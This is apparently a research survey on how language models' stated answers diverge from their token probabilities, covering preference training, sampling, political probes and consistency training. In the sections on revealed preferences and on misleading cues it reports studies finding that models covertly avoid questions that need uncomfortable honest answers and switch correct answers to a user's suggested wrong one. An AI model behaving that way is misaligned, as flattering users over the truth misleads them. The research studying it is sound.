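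The format of the task seems to matter more than whether the test is explicit. Scores were highest, usually near 1, when the model had to name one group, as in the decision and fill-in-the-blank tasks. They were lowest for the story continuations, where one of the three options was neutral. A score of 0.5 means different things in these tasks, because random choices would be stereotypical a third of the time with three options and less often with seven castes. The last task instructed the model to follow "common societal perceptions", but GPT-5.4-mini went against the stereotype 93% of the time.

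The study also found, independently of these comparisons, that the models refused fill-in-the-blank prompts more often when the description was negative. For race, they refused 13.6% of negative prompts and 3.4% of positive ones, and for caste 8.7% and 1.0%. A model may therefore decline to link a lower caste with being "polluted" but readily link Brahmins with being "pure". A test that counted only insults would miss the link between Brahmins and purity. Like the word-list results, though, all of these results come from written answers and don't directly measure the underlying probabilities.

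### Questionnaires and likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the gap more closely in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They compared eight open models' answers to questionnaires about values with the probabilities the models give to replies that express those values. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, and the standard questionnaires covered ten human values, such as benevolence and power, and five personality traits.

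For the probabilities, the researchers used 104 real questions that people had asked chatbots or advice columns, each with five possible replies. An earlier study had asked 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking and linked the replies to values and traits through those people's questionnaire results. The score for a value c is an average of averages:

score(c) = average over questions of [average log P(reply | question) for the replies linked to c]

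Each method ranks the values from the one the model scores highest to the one it scores lowest. The researchers compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the rankings from two questionnaires about values was 0.74 on average. Between a questionnaire and the probabilities, it was only about 0.3, with large differences between models. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.72 with the longer questionnaire, while Qwen3-30B was at −0.08.

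The study only partly addresses a weakness in its probability ranking, which adds up the log probabilities of whole replies without directly comparing replies to the same question. Longer texts tend to score lower, so a value can rank low because the replies linked to it are long. The disagreement with the questionnaires remained after averaging per token, but averaging can't remove differences between the questions. Noise in the probabilities could therefore explain some of the low correlation. Comparing replies of similar length to the same question, as in a minimal pair, would be a stronger test.

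The same study has better evidence that the questionnaire answers are misleading. Models could usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item was about, but they could hardly ever tell which one a reply to a real question expressed. The purpose of an item that mentions "a forgiving nature" is fairly obvious. The researchers therefore rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The models' answers became less consistent. The share of variation in answers to the personality questionnaire explained by the trait behind an item fell from 49% to 24%. The drop for values, from 53% to 43%, was smaller and not statistically significant.

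Four of the models had base versions to compare. The value behind an item explained 61% of the variation in the tuned versions' answers, compared with 42% in the base versions', but this increase disappeared with the rewritten items. Tuning also raised the questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching probability scores rose in seven and fell in five. The probabilities changed in similar ways across the four pairs, but not in the direction the questionnaires suggested.

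The questionnaire answers and the probabilities differed especially clearly in political role-play. The researchers told seven models to answer as a left-wing or a right-wing person, then compared the shift in their values with real differences in a European survey. A score of 1 means the models shifted in the same direction as people, and −1 means they shifted in the opposite direction. For the right-wing role, the score was 0.70 on the longer questionnaire and −0.69 on the probabilities. For the left-wing role, the scores were 0.86 and 0.65. The models could therefore play both roles convincingly on the questionnaire, but only the left-wing role carried over to the replies they were likely to give.

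### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. Several studies have looked for a similar difference in language models. In the 2026 paper *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to the earlier paper of that name on answer tokens), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues show how much the result depends on which answers the model is allowed to give.

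In this study, 24 models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, two at a time, which gave a ranking of their stated preferences. Their revealed preferences came from choosing between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas that set the values against each other. A second model sorted the replies, so this study also measures written choices rather than probabilities.

When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the rankings varied widely. It was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7 for that model and also rose for most others. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for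 many models because so few clear choices remained. Some Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma.

The first figure alone suggests a large gap between Llama's principles and its choices, while the second alone suggests rather good agreement. The second seems fairer because it doesn't treat a forced guess as a firm view. A model that answers "it depends" to an abstract question and then picks an action in a detailed case hasn't contradicted itself. Still, discarding neutral answers removes the comparisons where disagreement is most likely, so 0.7 is not an estimate of how well stated values predict behavior in general.

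When the researchers put a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, its choices didn't reliably match the ranking better. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested.

Dilemmas of this kind may not reveal preferences at all. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticize an earlier study for describing a runaway trolley to a model and treating its answer as a revealed preference, since the model had no reason to think it faced a real choice. The same objection applies to the 3,000 written dilemmas. In their own experiments, 20 models had to choose one of two tasks and then carry it out.

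Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which they call covert sycophancy. After adjusting for 14 other features of the questions, a high level of "uncomfortable truth" lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so the models would choose an otherwise similar question over it about 86% of the time. The researchers didn't ask the models whether they avoid such questions, so the finding doesn't show that the models deny this preference. The models also labeled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels.

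### A partisan axis in Llama 3.1

Tests of political leanings also force answers. Many studies have reported that chatbots lean left, usually based on tests that make them agree or disagree with a series of statements. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, points out that such tests rule out the balanced reply a tuned model would normally give. She looked instead at the hidden states of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

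In earlier work, a probe had learned to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by the tuned model's hidden states as it read 190,491 of their tweets. The probe defines a direction in the hidden states, and multiplying any hidden state h by that direction ω gives a partisan score:

s = h · ω

Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on politics, history, science and everyday life, and calculated a score for each from the 18th of the model's 32 layers. Positive scores correspond to Republican tweets and negative scores to Democratic tweets.

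| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range depends heavily on one sentence. The base model's highest score, for "The Heritage Foundation promotes", is almost five standard deviations above its average. The standard deviation is a more reliable measure, and it also shrank to less than a third of its original size.

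The text changed along with the scores. The base model continued the sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government, while the tuned model described it as a conservative think tank. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The tuned model gave a neutral overview of both topics. The two models gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

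Tam then tried to steer the models by adding a vector to their hidden states as they wrote. She used a method that breaks hidden states into thousands of features and picked some that responded to partisan tweets. Strengthening the feature for attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. However, the earlier work had steered the tuned model along the whole partisan direction, which did produce partisan text, although sometimes for the wrong side.

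Steering can still make the tuned model produce partisan text, but the single features that worked on the base model did not work on it. Tam concludes that tuning cut the connection between the model's partisan structure and its output. The whole-axis result suggests that tuning weakened the connection without cutting it, and she tested the single features on only 12 prompts. She also notes that steering moved both models' partisan scores by the same amount, but this was inevitable, because adding the same vector to any hidden state changes its product with ω by the same amount.

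The study also covers only one small model, from 2024. It measures hidden states and samples of text, not token probabilities, so it doesn't show how much probability the tuned model still gives to a partisan reply. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions, because the probe learned its direction from the tuned model. The tuned model's scores don't translate simply into opinions either. They averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text was balanced, and about two thirds of that offset was a constant that came from the congressional tweets used in the analysis.

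The base model's replies also lean in different political directions, so they don't reveal a single leaning that the tuned model then hides. It wrote in favor of abortion rights and against Medicare for All, and it wrote one sentence on behalf of a conservative think tank and another on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union. A model trained to continue text writes in whatever voice the opening words suggest, so its partisan replies are better evidence of how people write about these subjects than of a political view of its own.

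## Does post-training narrow the gap or widen it?

Post-training turns a base model, which can write as many different speakers, into one that responds as a single assistant. It does this by changing the model's probabilities, but not all of them equally. If it changes only the model's stated answers or only its probability scores, the gap between them may widen, though it may narrow if the answers improve while the scores stay the same.

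### The objective of preference training

In preference training, a model earns a reward for each reply and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective for a prompt x and a reply y:

maximize: average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

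Here π stands for the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref for those of the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the replies the model itself would write, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

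The new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.30 and the only other answer 0.70, and the first answer's reward is higher by 2β. The first answer's weight becomes 0.30 × e² = 2.22, while the other's stays at 0.70, so the first answer's new probability is 2.22 / 2.92 = 0.76. If β were a quarter as large, the same difference in reward would raise that probability above 0.999.

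The 0.76 combines an old estimate with a reward, so it doesn't measure how often people give this answer or the chance that it is right. Developers often intend this. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should be aware of the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its replies.

A small β also makes probabilities more extreme. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without any penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on a single text, even if the reward reflects human preferences perfectly. The penalty prevents this in principle, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings, such as a small β, even the ideal solution tends to concentrate on few replies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*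 (2026) considers tasks where a reply is either right or wrong. Ideally, training would remove the wrong replies and keep the base model's ranking of the right ones. If the network can't represent that distribution exactly, the theory predicts that a small β will make it concentrate its probability on ever fewer of the right replies.

The solution also applies to each prompt separately. If all replies to a prompt earn the same reward, the ideal solution leaves their probabilities unchanged. Rewarding correct answers to "Which sentence is correct?" could therefore improve a model's answers about grammar without changing its sentence scores. The adjectives changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mainly when a prompt named a race, which is consistent with this.

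But real models use the same parameters in every context, so training in one context can change the probabilities in another. For instance, sentence scores became less accurate in tuned models, although developers have no reason to reward bad grammar.

### New wordings of a learned preference

How well a change carries over depends partly on the exact words. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning a language model into a judge of replies. An explicit reward model adds a layer that calculates a reward from the final hidden state. An implicit reward model calculates the reward from the language model's own probabilities, as β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], a formula that comes from rearranging the solution above. Both learn from the same comparisons.

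In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these replies perfectly, even when the statements were new. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have got half of them right, so training had made the implicit models tend to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

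Training a model to say "yes" more often needn't make it say "sure" more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.30 each, and "sure" and "nope" 0.20 each. Training then raises the logit of "yes" by 2 and lowers that of "no" by 2. The new probabilities are about 0.83 for "yes", 0.02 for "no", and 0.075 each for "sure" and "nope". The model now agrees much more often, but "sure" has become less likely and is still no more likely than "nope".

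Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-word replies when training leaves the hidden states fixed. The effect can be worse with longer replies, where raising the probability of one word can lower that of another word that fits the same context, even if the two mean the same thing.

The weakness of implicit reward models is specific to wording. After training on ordinary chat comparisons, they were right 60.2% of the time on paraphrased or translated replies, compared with 66.5% for explicit reward models. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not focus on, the implicit models did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%. Still, a researcher who scores a tuned model on unfamiliar wording may miss a preference that is obvious in its answers.

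The same paper also describes a model that learned to judge answers but not to write them. Pythia-1B, a small model, was trained to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. As an implicit reward model, it ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but it never wrote a valid route itself. Training had made valid routes more likely relative to the reference model, but not likely enough to appear in its replies.

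### Preferred replies aren't always more probable

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that preference training often didn't make preferred replies more probable than rejected ones. The paper measured ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the preferred reply at least as much probability as the rejected one. Tuned models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on most of the common preference datasets.

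The ideal solution would do far better. If a share α of raters prefers reply w to reply l, the standard model of preferences gives

π(w | x) / π(l | x) = [π_ref(w | x) / π_ref(l | x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

With 70% of raters on one side and a β of 0.1, the last factor is about 4,800. Ideal training would therefore make the preferred reply the more likely one even if the reference model had given it a thousandth of the other reply's probability. For Llama 2 7B Chat, Chen and colleagues calculated that ideal training would typically reach 99% accuracy on one set of comparisons. The model's actual accuracy was 40%, or 53% when log probabilities were averaged per token. Preferred replies tend to be longer, and longer replies tend to have lower total probabilities, which helps explain why the first figure is below 50%.

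DPO, which trains on the pairs directly, can reduce its training loss without correcting a ranking, because the loss depends on how far the two replies have moved from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred reply a log probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. Training moves them to −58 and −53. With a β of 0.1, the margin that DPO measures is

0.1 × [(−58 + 60) − (−53 + 50)] = 0.5

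The loss, −log σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), falls from 0.69 to 0.47, but the rejected reply is still about 150 times (e⁵) more probable than the preferred one. To reverse the ranking, the loss would have to fall below 0.31.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At the point where the model did best on held-out data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs of replies that the model had ranked wrongly at the start. Most of the improvement came from widening the probability gap in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

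Ranking accuracy is not a good measure of an assistant, as the researchers say. Users see only the replies the model writes, and these can improve even while the model ranks other people's replies badly. In the experiments, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's replies rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while quality fell.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and many developers have since changed their training recipes. The study also didn't ask the models which reply they preferred, so it didn't measure the gap. But the mathematics of DPO hasn't changed, so a low probability for a reply is still poor evidence that preference training failed to teach a model to favor that kind of reply.

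### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a much more direct conflict between answers and probabilities. They told GPT-4o to choose between options with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated the request in 200 separate calls. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B. They also told it to return 1 and 5 half the time each, and never 2, 3 or 4. It avoided 2, 3 and 4, but returned the same number in every call instead of splitting its answers between 1 and 5.

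To measure the error, the researchers used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is the share of probability on the wrong options. If the target is to choose A 70% of the time, a model that always chooses A scores ½ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

Across five such targets, the average error was 0.52. Pointing out the bias, giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning brought it no lower than 0.43. When the researchers instead asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, either as percentages or as a list of sample outcomes, the error was 0.03.

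The 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt had already stated the distribution, and a model can repeat "70% and 30%" without understanding much about chance. Listing sample outcomes is also easier than generating them in separate calls, since the model can balance new outcomes against those it has already written.

The sampling error is harder to excuse, because the model only has to assign the right probabilities and the sampling program supplies the randomness. In some of these tests, the model's top two logits differed by more than 14. Producing a 70/30 split from that difference would require a temperature of nearly 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

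A second experiment tested knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one in the role of 100 different people. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46 compared with the real results. When the model was instead asked once how the public had answered, the average error was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these direct estimates were worst, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the role-play. So the model could roughly describe public opinion, but its simulated respondents did not reproduce that description.

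Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the role-play error from 0.46 to 0.36. Some of that improvement could come from biases toward certain letters and positions canceling out. But the simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, which wouldn't happen from random variation alone.

### The same test at each stage of training

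To find out where the sampling error comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From the base to the tuned version, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. The one clear exception among the individual targets was a 70/30 split, where the tuned Llama came within 0.02 and its base version was off by 0.15. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three did badly on the two uneven distributions over five options.

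OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, so the error can be measured after each one. It was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased the error by about the same amount, and reinforcement learning increased it by less. Since each stage builds on the one before, these figures don't show what DPO would do alone.

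Mistral's error more than doubled after tuning that its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without human feedback, so the preference objective can't be the only cause of the rise. Perhaps models learn a similar habit from examples that always show one confident answer, though the researchers didn't isolate the cause.

More training of any kind might also have damaged the model's sampling. As a control, Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same base model on trillions of additional tokens that weren't instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned model's error was 0.540.

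Another objection is that tuned models usually get a different prompt format, the problem that complicates the comparison of grammar scores. The researchers dealt with this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the weights gradually. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a multiple α of the difference back to the base:

weights = base + α · (tuned − base)

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model the developers released, and 1.25 goes beyond that tuned model.

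| α | Error, OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | Error, Qwen2.5 tuned |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

As α went from 0 to 1.25, the probability of the favorite answer also rose, from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. A change of prompt can't explain any of this, so most of the effect must come from the weights.

In these tests, post-training moved the probabilities away from the distribution the user requested. The gap probably widened as a result, but the researchers didn't publish descriptions from the base models. If the base models were also poor at describing distributions, post-training may have improved the answers while making the probabilities less accurate.

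### Random numbers and human choices

Requests for a random number show the same concentration even when no distribution is stated. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* calculated the exact probability of every whole number in a range and compared 15 base models with their tuned versions. Each tuned model was further from uniform than its base. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma 3 4B's distance from uniform was 0.135 before tuning and 0.966 after, out of a possible 0.967. The tuned model gave 17 a probability of almost exactly 1 when the opening "Answer: " was supplied.

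Tuning also changed which numbers the models avoided. Base models chose multiples of 10 inside the range about as often as chance would predict, and they chose the lowest and highest numbers less often than others. Tuned models almost never chose any of these. People also tend to avoid endpoints, but the psychological account the study tested doesn't predict the avoidance of round numbers.

The base models received two solved examples and the tuned models received a chat prompt, so the format could explain some of the difference. The models also weren't asked how a random number should behave. The study does show that the concentration is in the model's own probabilities, because discarding the least likely tokens, as many chat programs do, typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

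If post-training stops a model's probabilities from following what people write, it should also make them worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They gave each model the instructions and earlier trials, then measured the probability it assigned to the participant's next response.

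Base models predicted human behavior better than post-trained models in almost every comparison. The average difference was small: 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as newer base models got better at predicting human behavior. Binz and colleagues call this difference "post-training misalignment", by which they mean a poorer match with human behavior, not a failure to do what users intend.

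The researchers found that the models' favored responses matched people's choices less often after tuning, so tuning must have done more than make the models more certain of the responses they already favored. This loss isn't inevitable, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses, became better at predicting people in new experiments.

Tuned models can predict people's decisions better than base models when people behave as a textbook would recommend. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. Base models were the better predictors by nearly ten to one in bargaining and other games with several rounds, where people reward and punish each other. Tuned models were better in one-shot games, in choices between lotteries and in the first round of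 the longer games. Post-training seems to shift the probabilities from what people do toward what they should do.

The gap is harder to interpret in a tuned model. Its probabilities and stated answers may agree better because both now reflect an ideal answer, but the probabilities may have become a worse record of how people speak and act.

### Giving way to a hint

Post-training can also change a model's answers without removing the information behind them. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The simplest cue is a user saying something like "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Other cues include irrelevant facts, solved examples with wrong answers, and a false record of the model's earlier answers.

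A flip means that the model chose the right letter without the cue but the suggested wrong letter with it. The test compared the letters' probabilities directly, without letting the models reason first. Among questions that OLMo-2 answered correctly without the cue, the share that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. This increase came before any preference training, so rewards for pleasing users can't explain it.

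The 57.7% figure combines several kinds of cue, and only some of them involve agreeing with the user, which is what sycophancy usually means. The final OLMo-2 model accepted a false record of its own earlier answer about 99% of the time. It may have learned to treat everything in a conversation as relevant, which is useful when nothing in it has been falsified.

Across all questions, base models from four of the five families flipped less than 4% as often as their tuned versions. Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after. These counts also depend on how many questions each model could answer, so the OLMo-2 percentages are a fairer comparison. Both versions received the same prompts, which rules out a difference in format.

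Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. Its base model flipped 5,580 times and its tuned model about 3,680 times. Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to select and write some of this base model's training text, so it may have learned to flip from them. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test that explanation, but it suggests that base and tuned models are less distinct than their names imply.

The hidden states changed along with the answers. In tuned models, a probe predicted from the hidden states whether a cue would cause a flip, well above chance and on question sets it hadn't trained on. The same information was weak in most base models. Subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states of tuned models made between 7% and 20% of the flipped answers correct again, compared with fewer than 5% for a random direction.

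This study compares a model's answers in two contexts, not its answers with its sentence scores. It is still relevant to the gap because it shows that a tuned model can have the right answer available but give a wrong one when the user favors it. The model's answer to a leading question is therefore poor evidence of how it would answer a neutral one.

### Does post-training change only the style?

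If post-training changed only the style of a model's replies, most of the gap would already exist in the base model. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before post-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and needs little data. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes later support for this idea. Given the same preceding text, base and tuned models usually had the same most probable next token. They differed mostly on words that set the style, and less often as the reply went on.

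*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found the largest changes in the first words of a reply. An opening such as "To find" led the model to calculate in steps, which made a correct result more likely, so even a change of style can affect accuracy. This also fits the finding that supplying the opening words can bring out information that a first-token score would miss.

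Comparing only the most probable tokens can miss important changes, though. If the probability of the most probable answer rises from 0.59 to 0.95, the top token stays the same and the comparison shows no difference. When a hint makes a model switch its answer from B to C, only one token changes, even though that token is the answer.

Reasoning models fit the hypothesis less well. Li and colleagues compared the top tokens of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with those of smaller models. The share of tokens that differed from those of ordinary tuned and base models fell to about 0.2 early in the reply, then rose and stayed around 0.3. The differences were concentrated at the start of each sentence, often in words such as "wait" or "perhaps". A small reasoning model from the same family differed much less, so size alone can't account for the result. Many of these words determine whether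 the model checks its work, even though they look like matters of style.

*Represented but misread* (2026) provides stronger evidence against a purely superficial change. It studied how models judge whether an AI wrote a text. The models' hidden states contained useful information about this, but their answers often ranked the texts in the opposite order, and the paper links the decline in the answers to post-training. The change involved weights in early layers and affected how the models used the text when processing the question. In some models, including Gemma 3, less of the information reached the point where the answer begins. The paper concludes that the hypothesis of a superficial change holds for how models represent a text, but not for the model as a whole.

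*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the original claim more precise. It measures how long a program has to be to get good performance from a model on a given task. For base models, the program could need to be megabytes or even gigabytes long, while after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach, but the answers can still change a lot, and some abilities can remain harder to reach than others.

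The number-choice results are also evidence against the idea that post-training changes only how responses open. The tuned models still concentrated their probability on a few numbers when the study supplied the opening words. In OLMo-2, the sampling error and the flips both increased during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that teaches format according to the hypothesis.

### Results by domain

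The effect of post-training on the gap varies by domain, and researchers have measured it in different ways. Grammar is the only domain in the table where the gap narrowed on average. Where the gap widened, sometimes the answers changed and sometimes the probabilities did, so a wider gap doesn't always mean the answers have become less accurate.

| Domain | Change in the gap | What moved | Evidence |
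|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Narrowed on average, widened in some Qwen models, reversed in Gemma 4 | Mostly the scores, which became less accurate | Chen and Jumelet |
| Sampling from a given distribution | Probably widened, but without descriptions from base models | The probabilities, which concentrated on one option | Jang and colleagues |
| Confidence | Widened slightly | Both rose, and stated confidence became less well calibrated on average | Zhang and colleagues |
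| Racial stereotypes, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Widened between prompts that named a group and prompts that used its dialect | The probabilities after naming the group | Hofmann and colleagues |
| Personal values | Probably widened | Questionnaire answers rose fairly consistently, while the probabilities moved both ways | Song, Choi and colleagues |
| Known answers with a misleading cue | Widened between answers with and without the cue in four families, narrowed in Qwen2.5 | The answers given after the cue | Gupta and colleagues |
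| Recognizing AI-written text | Widened between hidden states and answers | Mostly the answers, which became less accurate | *Represented but misread* |
| Factual recall | Unknown, for lack of a comparison with base models | Unknown | Gekhman and colleagues |

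## Can a model be trained to make its answers and its probabilities agree?

Ordinary post-training changes the gap between a model's answers and its probabilities as a side effect. Since 2023, several groups have trained models specifically to make the two agree, and they have often succeeded on the tasks they trained on. The effects on accuracy have been more mixed.

### Keeping the pairs that agree

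In 2023, ChatGPT could answer "what is 7+8?" with 15 and then call "7+8=15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues studied this kind of contradiction in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023). A model first answers a question (as the generator) and then judges whether its answer is right (as the validator). It is consistent if it approves its own answer. Both steps use stated answers, while later work also used the model's probabilities.

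A model that approved everything would pass this test perfectly. So the researchers sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which the validator should reject, or had the validator choose between two texts in random order. With these changes, consistency by chance is about 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, and Alpaca-30B, an early open model, was consistent 60% of the time.

Their training method needs no answer key. The researchers collected pairs of generator and validator replies, discarded the inconsistent pairs, fine-tuned the model on the rest and repeated the process with the new model. Three rounds raised Alpaca-30B's consistency from 65.1% to 94.1% (the starting figure is higher here because the model reasoned step by step on arithmetic). Fine-tuning on all the pairs gave a consistency of only 63.4%. The method also raised consistency by 15 to 21 points on writing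 styles and types of question that weren't in the training data.

Accuracy mostly improved too, probably because answers that pass the model's own check are more often right. But nearly all of that improvement came in the first round. On a task that required changing a single number in an equation to reach a new total, consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0% between the first and third rounds, while the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. This may be because the validator checked only the arithmetic, so it could approve a correct sum that broke the rule about changing only one number.

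### Matching two rankings

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared the generator and validator over many candidate answers, including ones the model would rarely write. Gemma-2-2B completed "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", for example, but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The researchers calculated two log-odds for each candidate and measured the correlation between them:

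generator = log [P(answer | question) / (1 − P(answer | question))]

validator = log [P("Yes" | question about the answer) / P("No" | question about the answer)]

RankAlign trains the validator to rank candidates in the generator's order. If the generator gives candidate w more probability than candidate l, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log P("Yes" | w) − log P("Yes" | l)])

where σ is the same function as in DPO and β sets the sensitivity. Suppose the validator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 for w and 0.8 for l. With β at 1, the loss is 0.96, and swapping the two probabilities would lower it to 0.49. The calculation is the same whether w is a right answer or a wrong one.

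Across models and tasks, the correlation rose by 0.318 on average. The results for Gemma-2-2B show a possible drawback. The last two columns give the generator's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is always the most probable and 0.5 if it is always the second most probable.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Generator before | Generator after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
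| Name a thing's category | 0.764 | 0.942 | 0.194 | 0.221 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 0.584 | 0.766 | 0.179 | < 0.01 |
| Supply a passage's last word | 0.061 | 0.600 | 0.790 | 0.529 |
| Answer trivia questions | 0.194 | 0.568 | 0.528 | 0.096 |

The trivia data contained only correct answers, so an ideal validator would approve all of them, even those to which the generator gave a low probability. RankAlign training lowered the validator's approval rate from 63.7% to 39.8%. Plain fine-tuning on correct answers raised the rate to 99.9% and left the correlation at 0.184. The model with much better agreement was therefore worse at both answering and checking. Llama-3.2-3B's generator lost little accuracy on the trivia and last-word tasks, so the damage isn't inevitable.

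Agreement carried over to other tasks unevenly. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on trivia by 0.197 but lowered it on last words by 0.109. Training on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 0.203.

### Rare answers can be right

The target itself is partly at fault, because a correct answer can be improbable merely because people rarely use it. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how the two probabilities should relate if the model were a rational speaker. When someone asks for a right answer, the probability of answer y is

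P(y is right) × average chance of choosing y when it is right

When someone asks for a wrong answer, it is

P(y is wrong) × average chance of choosing y when it is wrong

If those two average chances are equal, they cancel, and

P(y is right) / P(y is wrong) = P(y | asked for a right answer) / P(y | asked for a wrong answer)

Suppose a model asked for a noble gas writes "helium" with probability 0.40 and "oganesson" with probability 0.002. Asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it writes them with probabilities 0.004 and 0.00002. Helium is 200 times as likely as oganesson in both cases, but each is 100 times as likely under the first request as under the second, so the validator should give each answer about 99%. This figure depends on the equal chances, an assumption the researchers acknowledge is hard to check.

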